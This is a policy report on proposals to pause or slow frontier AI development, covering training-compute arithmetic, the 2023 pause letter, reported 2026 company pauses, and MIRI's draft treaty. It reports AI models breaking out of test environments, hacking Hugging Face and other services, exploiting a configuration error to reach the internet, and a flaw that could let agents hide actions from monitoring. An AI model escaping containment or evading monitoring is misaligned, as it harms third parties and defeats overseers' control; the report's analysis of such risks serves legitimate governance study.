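# Kinds of proposals to pause or slow frontier AI development

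## How frontier AI is built and where it could be slowed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of that work. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, legislators and people inside the companies have proposed ways to pause or slow it. Some fear that AI systems will escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Others worry that jobs will disappear faster than societies can adapt, or that AI systems will speed up AI research until nobody can follow it. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

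Proposals for a "pause" would restrict different activities. One would stop large training runs, another would stop the construction of data centres, and a third would let companies train any model but forbid them to offer it to the public. What each proposal would slow depends on how companies make frontier models.

### From chip factory to public release

An AI chip consists of a logic die (the silicon that does the calculating) and stacks of fast memory, which the manufacturer joins in a step called advanced packaging. Packaging and memory, rather than logic dies, limited production in 2025, according to *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses from the research institute Epoch AI. Few firms can do any of these steps at volume, which makes chip-making a chokepoint where a government could constrain the whole industry by regulating a handful of companies.

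The chips go into data centres, which supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. The company that builds a model often does not own the hardware it uses. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. ("Compute" means both computing work and the hardware that does it.) OpenAI owned no significant amount in 2024, and Epoch AI treats all of OpenAI's spending on compute that year as rent paid to cloud companies.

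The same data-centre chips can do several kinds of work. Developers first use them to test ideas on small models before committing to a large one. They then pretrain the large model, which is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model processes billions or trillions of examples while the training software adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

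Developers then refine the model through post-training. They train it further on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. This stage used to be a modest addition. Since early 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A newer model therefore does not necessarily take more training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

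A company can use a finished model internally before anyone outside has seen it. Staff may use it to write code or to run experiments for developing its successor. If they then use the successor in the same way to develop the next model, the result is recursive self-improvement. Outsiders know little about internal use, and a rule about products does not apply to it. Public release comes last, either through a service that the company controls or as open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and the developer cannot recall them. Running a finished model, whether internally or after release, is called inference.

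### How much computing a training run takes

Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a simple rule gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, shows where the six comes from. Passing one token forward through the model takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to correct the model, takes four: two to carry the error back through the layers and two to calculate the change each parameter needs. The European Commission (2025) gives the same rule in its guidance to developers under the EU's AI Act and applies it to a model with 3.8 billion parameters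 and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with a trillion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens would take 10^26 FLOP.

To turn FLOP into chips, one needs the speed of a chip in practice. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick, has a theoretical peak of 989 trillion operations a second. No training run sustains that, because chips wait for data and for each other. Meta's engineers measured 380 to 430 trillion per chip, around 40% of the peak, while training their largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, as they report in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). So 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second is a fair round figure. A hundred days have 8.64 million seconds, and a run of 10^26 FLOP then needs

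10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 290 chips. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Epoch AI assumes for 2024, the larger run costs roughly $100 million to $210 million and the smaller one $1 million to $2 million. The smaller run would fit on 36 or 37 eight-chip servers like those Meta used. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect than the larger run, which needs a large industrial site.

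The 29,000 chips in the example are a small share of a frontier developer's capacity. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity in 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one such chip), so the run would use less than 2% of it. The run could also last longer than 100 days. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and that there are economic reasons not to go beyond about nine months. Over nine months, the same 10^26 FLOP would need fewer than 11,000 chips, so a rule that counts chips and a rule that counts operations may not cover the same runs.

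The rule of six also omits some of the compute used in reinforcement learning, where the model generates many answers to each question. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds a forward pass for generating the answers and another for a reference model to the ordinary training compute. Regulators have to decide what to count in the total. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission asks developers to include the compute used to make non-public synthetic data (training examples that a model wrote), even examples they discarded. Developers may leave out exploratory research that only taught their staff something, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one (distillation). The guidelines attach duties to large models and do not cap compute, but a cap would require the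 same decisions about what to count, and developers could use each exemption to do work that the cap was meant to stop.

### R&D compute

The exemption for exploratory research matters most, because most of the money goes there. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026), the blogger felipecalerof estimates that final training runs use only about a tenth of R&D compute, which is everything a developer spends on building better models. The rest goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the company never releases.

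His figure rests on thin evidence, as he acknowledges. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which some $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The total comes from press reports on investor documents that still included projections for the last quarter, and $2 billion of it depends on Epoch AI's guess about how OpenAI spread research costs over several years. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) added two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public. Final runs took 12.3% of that spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, though around 40% of MiniMax's training figure is an estimate for a single family of video models. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a well-tuned final run does, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations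 performed than of the spending. Final runs were a minority of spending at all three companies, but the figure of a tenth comes only from OpenAI in 2024, and the proportions may have changed since.

Even the weaker claim counts against any plan that limits only the final run. Developers find most improvements in algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of compute yields, through experiments. A company could obey a limit on the size of each run and still find ways to get more capability from the runs it is allowed. The blogger concedes that some methods work only at large scale. He notes that reasoning models would not have worked at the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, however many experiments its researchers had run. A limit on large runs would therefore also slow the discovery of some methods, but nobody has a good measure of how many.

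### Two ways to classify the proposals

The blogger felipecalerof sorts the options by target and lever. The four targets are deployment (the use of finished models), training, AI R&D, and compute infrastructure. The three levers are hard caps, taxes, and regulation, which he uses broadly to cover licences, liability, prohibitions and duties to disclose. For example, a flat tax on every token a model produces is a tax on deployment, and a ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP is a cap on training. He notes that the levers overlap, since a strict enough licence works like a cap and liability can work like a tax.

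To choose among the twelve combinations, he advises targeting the stage where the harm arises and matching the lever to how the harm grows. If danger appears suddenly past some level of capability, a cap is better because it fixes the quantity directly, though nobody knows beforehand what it will cost the industry. If harm rises gradually, as it might with unemployment, a tax lets the most valuable uses continue and prices out the rest. He excludes chip factories as a target because he thinks restricting them would do too much collateral damage.

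The AI Futures Project asks more about enforcement. Its scheme amounts to five questions, with a range of answers to each.

| Question | Answers on the list |
|---|---|
| Target: what does the limit act on? | Measured capability; shares of compute for customers, safety research or AI R&D; the supply of compute; assessed risk; the use of AI in AI research; human researchers; public deployment; incentives to do research |
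| Incentive: how does the rule press on it? | A minimum or maximum, as a percentage or an absolute number; a tax or subsidy; a flat requirement, such as publishing all research |
| Authority: who stands behind it? | A national government; companies acting voluntarily; an international agreement |
| Auditor: who checks? | Independent firms; a government agency; staff of rival companies; the public; whistleblowers; possibly AI systems |
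| Access: what can the auditor see? | Public information; answers to set questions and test results; the systems an employee can see; daily work inside the company; compute use itself, for instance through taps on the network |

The grid of targets and levers puts a ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP in one cell, a cap on training, regardless of who enforces it. In the five-part scheme, the same ban could be a pledge that companies make and the public checks against whatever they choose to publish, or a treaty whose inspectors measure traffic between the chips. These two versions would have very different effects, so the scheme's last three questions draw important distinctions that the grid omits. The grid is better at showing which part of the production chain a limit misses.

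### Overhang

A limit on one stage of AI development leaves progress going on in the others. This can create an overhang, which is capability that becomes easier to reach during a slowdown and that someone could reach quickly once it ends. Suppose that a government forbids runs above 10^26 FLOP for three years and that algorithmic efficiency doubles each year (an illustrative rate). At the end, a permitted run does what 8 × 10^26 FLOP did at the start, and a capability that once took 29,000 chips takes about 3,600, or fewer if chips have also improved. When the limit lifts, developers can jump well past where they stopped. felipecalerof expects progress to "snap back" after a short pause, at a faster rate than if nobody had paused. Even before the limit lifts, as the forbidden level gets easier to reach, more actors can reach it and each gains more by defecting. This is a particular problem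 for a fixed ceiling, which stays at one number until somebody changes the rule. The AI Futures Project worries about a related stock of "dry tinder", chips that a slowdown has freed from capability work and that could feed a very fast advance if an agreement collapsed. It is hard to say how large an overhang would get, and felipecalerof thinks part of it could decay over several years because weaker demand for chips would also slow their improvement.

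### Three questions for each proposal

Proposals to slow AI development differ in which activities they restrict. A limit on release allows training and internal use to continue, and a limit on final training runs leaves most R&D spending untouched. The activities that continue determine how much time a slowdown gains and how much overhang builds up.

A government acting alone can move sooner than two governments can reach an agreement, but it can bind only the companies within its reach. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted alone, China would need about a year to catch up, so an American pause could last at most about a year without giving up the lead.

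A company could evade a limit on R&D compute by splitting itself into several entities, each under the threshold, or by reporting its research as inference, according to felipecalerof. Regulators could check for mislabeled research by subtracting inference from the company's total compute, but that only works if the company reports its inference honestly.

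## The 2023 open letter: a six-month pause on training

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned on the risks of powerful technologies since 2014, published the best-known proposal to pause AI, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter has since gathered 31,810 signatures.

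The letter would have let other AI development continue, and it asked researchers to focus on making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. During the six months, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors and strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would meanwhile set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power and make developers liable for harm.

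### What the letter left open

The signatories did not say how to measure a model's power. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) referred to models "larger than GPT-4" and then suggested training compute as a proxy, so that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. It did not specify the threshold, and OpenAI had not published how much compute it had used to train GPT-4.

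The choice of measure matters because each one covers different work. A limit on size would miss a smaller model trained on far more text, while a limit on compute could catch it. If a lab used post-training to make a model of about the same size outperform GPT-4, a ban on "more powerful" systems would cover the result, but a compute threshold might not. This looked like a detail in 2023, but post-training now accounts for a growing share of capability gains, so the choice could decide whether a pause covers most frontier work or only part of it. A ban based on capability has a practical drawback, because developers can calculate compute beforehand but cannot be certain how capable a model will be until they have trained it.

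It was clearer that the pause would have allowed small experiments, because the institute did not want to stop all research. Labs spend more of their R&D budgets on these experiments than on final training runs.

The signatories asked for a verifiable pause but did not say who would inspect the labs, what records the labs would have to hand over, or what the penalty for cheating would be. They also did not list the key actors, though the institute's staff said that only "a very small pool" of developers could train such models. They set a minimum length for the pause but no test for when training could resume.

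No leading lab announced a pause in response, and no government imposed a moratorium. Anthropic did commit to pausing if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined the campaign group Encode Justice in a letter on licensing, and in September 2025 it published a statement, now with 134,015 signatures, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely, and strong public support, a test that the 2023 letter lacked.

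By October 2026, a different group of supporters had revived the idea of a moratorium. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* publicised a joint call for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI. Members of IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, joined the call, including the Nigerian organisation Media Rights Agenda, which announced its support in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). They wanted the moratorium to cover frontier AI as a whole and to be global from the start. The 2023 signatories had asked for a pause only on training runs, with governments stepping in if the labs failed to act.

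### Why a short pause may gain little useful time

The blogger felipecalerof thinks a pause like the one in the letter would gain time at the wrong moment. He argues that preparation does the most good within a range of capabilities he calls a critical window. AI systems in this window are similar enough to the dangerous ones that researchers can study the problem directly, and capable enough to help with the work, but the danger has not fully arrived. A good slowdown, in his view, extends the time spent in this window.

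If developers pause for six months well before the window and then resume at their old pace, they reach every later level of capability six months late. They both enter and leave the window six months late, so they spend no more time inside it than they would have without the pause.

In practice, developers resume at a faster pace after a pause, because chips and methods have improved in the meantime and higher expected returns attract more investment. They make up part of the delay. If they are still catching up when they reach the window, they pass through it faster than they would have without a pause.

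In a hypothetical example, developers without a pause enter the window in month 24 and leave it in month 36. The pause lasts six months, and if developers do some catching up, they recover three of those months.

| Scenario | Enter window | Leave window | Months inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| Pause now, no catching up | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| Pause now, catching up before the window | 27 | 39 | 12 |
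| Pause now, catching up inside the window | 30 | 39 | 9 |
| Pause in month 30, catching up before leaving the window | 24 | 39 | 15 |

felipecalerof concludes that a slowdown has to last through the window. A limit that halved the pace of progress from month 24 onwards would give 24 months inside it.

How much of the delay developers recover depends on whether hardware and methods keep improving during the pause. Over six months they almost certainly would, because chip-makers plan further ahead than that and the 2023 letter did not ask developers to stop experiments. Staff could also keep using existing models to speed up their work, and by 2026 this help appeared to be substantial. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as the Associated Press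 reports in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. They attributed much of the difference to help from AI.

This has limits, since developers can find some methods only through large runs. Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run in late 2026 is the closest thing to a real case. According to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a note to his announcement that smaller-scale work would recover some of the lost time but far from all of it. His forecast is weak evidence because he heads the company concerned, but it fits a partial snap-back better than a complete one.

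The assumption about timing is much weaker. The table's last row shows that even a short pause adds useful time if it falls inside the window, but nobody knows where the window is. felipecalerof treats this uncertainty as a reason not to pause, because nobody can time a pause precisely. But it also means that nobody can be sure a particular pause is too early. A pause in March 2023 probably would have come too early. In September 2026, OpenAI halted training for 11 days and set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that the agents had found ways to escape their isolated environments and reach the live internet, and that the company had then made repairs. GPT-4 could hardly have been used for such a test. The episode supports felipecalerof's view that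 time is more valuable close to the danger, and it also suggests that a few days can be useful at that point.

He accepts that a complete pause could be right in some circumstances, such as when harm arrives suddenly without good warning signs, or when early preparation is worth nearly as much as late preparation. The second is plausible for laws and institutions because they take years to build whatever the state of the technology.

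The best defense of the letter is that a pause could give governments time to put lasting rules in place. The Future of Life Institute conceded that governance would take longer than six months to set up, but argued that a pause could "channel the political will" to do it. As evidence, its staff noted that UNESCO had already used the letter to press governments for faster progress on AI ethics. No lab had paused by then, so this effect came from the letter's publicity. With an actual pause, even if developers later made up three months of a six-month delay, legislators would still have three extra months. That time would be worth little unless they had lasting rules in force by the end of it. Governments may also need the extra time less than they did in 2023. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to pace frontier development with little setup time,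 in which case the main obstacle is willingness to act.

### What companies paused in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, but smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI did not announce a halt to pretraining. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and was still holding back some smaller experimental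 runs at the start of September.

The next halt was shorter and broader. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI also suspended internal inference, which a training ban would not normally cover. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October. The Tribune reports that the halt lasted 11 days, which would put its start on 20 September, although NDTV dates the incident to 2 September.

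On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. No incident had prompted the delay. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company was using the time to protect its model weights from theft and improve its training data, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Smaller-scale research and product launches continued, although Anthropic held back the general release of some newer models.

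| Pause | What stopped | What went on | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter (proposal) | Training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Other research; use of existing models | At least six months |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and internal inference with the most capable models | Security tests by AI agents | 11 days |
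| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller-scale research; product launches | At least six weeks |

A developer could have followed OpenAI's August rule while pretraining its largest model ever, and Anthropic's rule while running reinforcement learning on its existing models, though headlines described all three company measures as pauses or delays in training. A law against "training" would have to specify whether it covers pretraining, reinforcement learning, or both.

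Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents his measure as a way to slow AI development rather than stop or pause it, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He considers six weeks substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and Chinese developers seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute answered worries about foreign competitors by saying they could not catch up in six months. On Amodei's figures, a six-month pause by US companies alone would now erase at least half of their lead over China, and perhaps all of it.

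Outsiders could do little to check any of these measures. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had reported several vulnerabilities they found in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

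Anthropic's delay is even harder to confirm because, as the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. The post nevertheless accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. The company had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had welcomed the companies' temporary slowdowns that summer as a first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

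## The MIRI draft treaty: a fixed ceiling on training compute

The signatories of the 2023 letter did not say how to measure the models they wanted to stop. Later that year, Andrea Miotti, who then worked at the AI company Conjecture, drafted a treaty with a numerical limit in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023). Every member state would ban AI systems that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and regulate those that took between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. The ban would have no end date, but an international agency could lift the ban once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

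In November 2025, the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a much fuller plan, a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Two of MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) kept Miotti's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP but added restrictions on research and a detailed system for tracking chips. They want the halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades, and they describe their numbers as best guesses.

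### What the agreement would restrict

The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show the treaty's technical body the code, the training data and an estimate of the compute. Training could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the facility had approved it in writing. They would check that the developer used only methods from an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

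The draft defines training as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its limits would therefore apply to both the reinforcement learning that OpenAI stopped in August 2026 and the pretraining that Anthropic delayed in November. The draft does not settle whether compute used to generate synthetic training data counts towards the total, a question the European Commission had to answer in its own guidelines.

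A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, and the draft treats all further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. According to Scher and colleagues, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released many of them as open weights, so governments could not stop people from using them, but they could stop anyone from improving them much. Miotti's proposal went further and would have banned the possession and use of systems above his ceiling. Read literally, that would have outlawed GPT-4, which MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement lists as the first model to exceed 10^25 FLOP.

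A developer might try to get around the post-training limit with a series of runs, each just under 10^23 FLOP. The draft does not specify whether the compute from such runs would be counted together. But inspectors would have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, so they could refuse these.

Enforcing these limits requires governments to know where the chips are. The treaty would give them 120 days to move every set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sites declared to the technical body. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to house them in a larger facility and use them remotely. New chips would go directly from the factory to declared sites, and the treaty's governing council could cap yearly production. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was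 doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used efficiently, need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the monitored level, and two years to perform 10^24, the banned level. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored level, but the banned level would be impractical. Eight such clusters working together, with about $4 million worth of chips in total, could reach the banned level in three months, so the draft counts chips that are networked to do a job together as one cluster, wherever they are.

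The research rules cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, training methods that work outside monitored sites or evade the compute limits, advances in making AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. The technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which it would monitor, and banned research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

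### A coalition led by the United States and China

An executive council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could admit others later. Scher and colleagues start with these two because they lead in AI and have the influence to bring in other countries. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, half the time the AI Futures Project estimates. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

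The council decides by consensus, including on inspections. Once it approves one, the member has to open the suspected site within 24 hours, but China or the United States could block any inspection on its own territory. Each would therefore have to rely on its own intelligence services to monitor the other, which the draft protects by forbidding members to interfere with one another's satellites and other means of surveillance. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same compute limits but a council of 15 members, which approves inspections by majority vote. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five of the seats. Majority voting removes the veto, but it might make the treaty harder for the two leading powers to accept.

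If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft also authorises "protective actions". A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its facilities. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as sanctions and visa bans. Other members agree not to retaliate.

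Countries outside the treaty could face the same actions. They also could not buy AI chips or chip-making equipment from members, while members could keep using chips under supervision. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips during that time.

Scher and colleagues spell out the threat of force because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. They cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. They acknowledge that such precedents show that states can take these measures but not that the measures work. North Korea, for example, left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions.

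### Why a fixed ceiling erodes

If a treaty limits only compute, rising algorithmic efficiency wears the limit down, and how fast depends on the yearly rate. Suppose that a capability takes C operations today and that the compute needed for it falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it takes

C ÷ r^t

operations. If the requirement falls threefold a year, then after three years it has fallen by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A developer who stays under a fixed ceiling can then build what first took 27 times as much compute. If it falls sixfold a year, the factor is 6 × 6 × 6 = 216.

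The table applies this to the 10^24 FLOP ceiling. It also shows how far the ceiling would have to fall to keep permitted models no more capable than they could be on the first day.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10^24 FLOP run can match after three years | Ceiling that would hold capability constant after three years | Time until that ceiling falls to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.6 years |
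| Threefold | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 2.6 years |

At the threefold rate, a permitted run would soon match a run of the size that first produced GPT-4. At the sixfold rate, it would match a run that used the original methods on more than 60,000 H100s for a hundred days. A ceiling that held capability constant would by then be below 10^22 FLOP, the draft's lowest threshold for reporting.

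The limit on undeclared chips would have to fall at the same rate. If it fell threefold each year, it would drop from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one in three years. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would fall to the level of home computers after roughly three and a half to five years, or two to three years at the sixfold rate. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as compute.

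These rates are very uncertain. The threefold figure is an average of past progress in language models, which Scher and colleagues take from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. The sixfold figure is only an illustration of faster progress. After three years, their cumulative effects differ by a factor of eight. An average also hides sudden jumps, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Ho's group estimated cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another jump of that size, combined with three years of threefold progress, would cut the compute needed by a factor of 27 × 7.2 ≈ 194, nearly as much as three years at the sixfold rate, and there might be little warning.

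Algorithmic progress could also be slower than its historical average. That average comes from a period when developers could publish freely and run ever larger experiments, and a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would end the largest experiments even without a research ban. But progress would have to slow enormously for a fixed ceiling to remain stable for decades. Even if algorithmic efficiency only doubled each year, a permitted run in ten years would be equivalent to one using about 1,000 times as much compute today.

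A research ban would also limit the overhang, because developers would have fewer new methods to apply if the treaty collapsed. But they would still have the chips, and Scher and colleagues accept that a country could break the agreement and start training quickly, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments had dismantled the chips and the factories. They chose to keep the chips running so that people could keep using existing AI.

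### How the thresholds would come down

The treaty's technical body could change the ceiling in the draft. It would test models trained within the permitted range of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP to see what developers could now achieve with a given amount of compute. If the models had become more capable despite the research ban, the body's director-general could propose lower limits on training and on the size of undeclared clusters. In an urgent case, the director-general could lower the limits immediately for 30 days. After that, the change would need the council's approval, so either the United States or China could reverse it. Scher and colleagues want a consensus rule so that political pressure cannot easily loosen the limits, but it also makes them harder to tighten.

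Miotti also expected his thresholds to fall, and his proposal has member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them. At the threefold rate, a ceiling can become three times too high between yearly reviews. A review every two months, closer to what some researchers recommend, would limit the error to about 20%.

Lower thresholds cover more developers and smaller sites, which are harder for inspectors to find. They also do not address models that developers trained legally under the old limit. The research ban is meant to reduce how often the threshold is lowered, but the treaty would probably need both the ban and lower thresholds.

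### How intrusive the research ban would be

To enforce this ban, a government would have to decide which ideas computer scientists may pursue and check whether they comply. It could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors from the United States and China inside organisations that do closely related work. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they argue that the alternatives are worse, because a treaty without a research ban would eventually fail or require surveillance of everyone's computers.

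The MIRI draft also argues that the ban would affect few people. It estimates that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and that only a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Those numbers are low enough for governments to keep in touch with most of the people who matter. But the ban also covers chip design and manufacture, and the main hardware companies employ about a million people. The draft suggests monitoring those companies instead of their individual employees. The hope is that the ban will have negligible effects outside AI, though the draft concedes that it might have to be "somewhat broad" within the field.

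They cite as precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on teaching and publishing AI methods could face the same constitutional challenge, and it would affect a field whose researchers have published much of their work.

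The paper answers the related worry about authoritarian government by comparing the treaty with having no treaty. It argues that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled power. It adds that safeguards such as narrow legal powers and public reporting could limit abuse of the treaty. The comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but people who think it is far off would have less reason to accept the surveillance.

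Enforcement is weakest against small groups. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies would notice a large secret project, but a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape detection. AI systems could also do some of the forbidden research. The draft lets people keep running existing models, which MIRI thought in August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to advance that research much. METR's later estimate that AI help accounts for much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes this assumption doubtful. Scher and colleagues warned that if AI could substantially automate AI development, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training, which would be even more invasive.

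### Ceilings in other blueprints

MIRI's ceiling is one of the lowest in the literature. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Four of them specify compute limits: the MIRI agreement; *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and three colleagues; *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre; and a plan for a global "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. An earlier review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), covers others, including a treaty by Tolga Bilge, a certification scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues, and a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI.

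Scholefield and colleagues also propose a conditional treaty. Developers could legally cross a compute threshold, but they would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

| Blueprint | Prohibition above | Oversight above |
|---|---|---|
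| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP: safeguards required |
| Scher and colleagues, MIRI agreement | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP: approval and monitoring |
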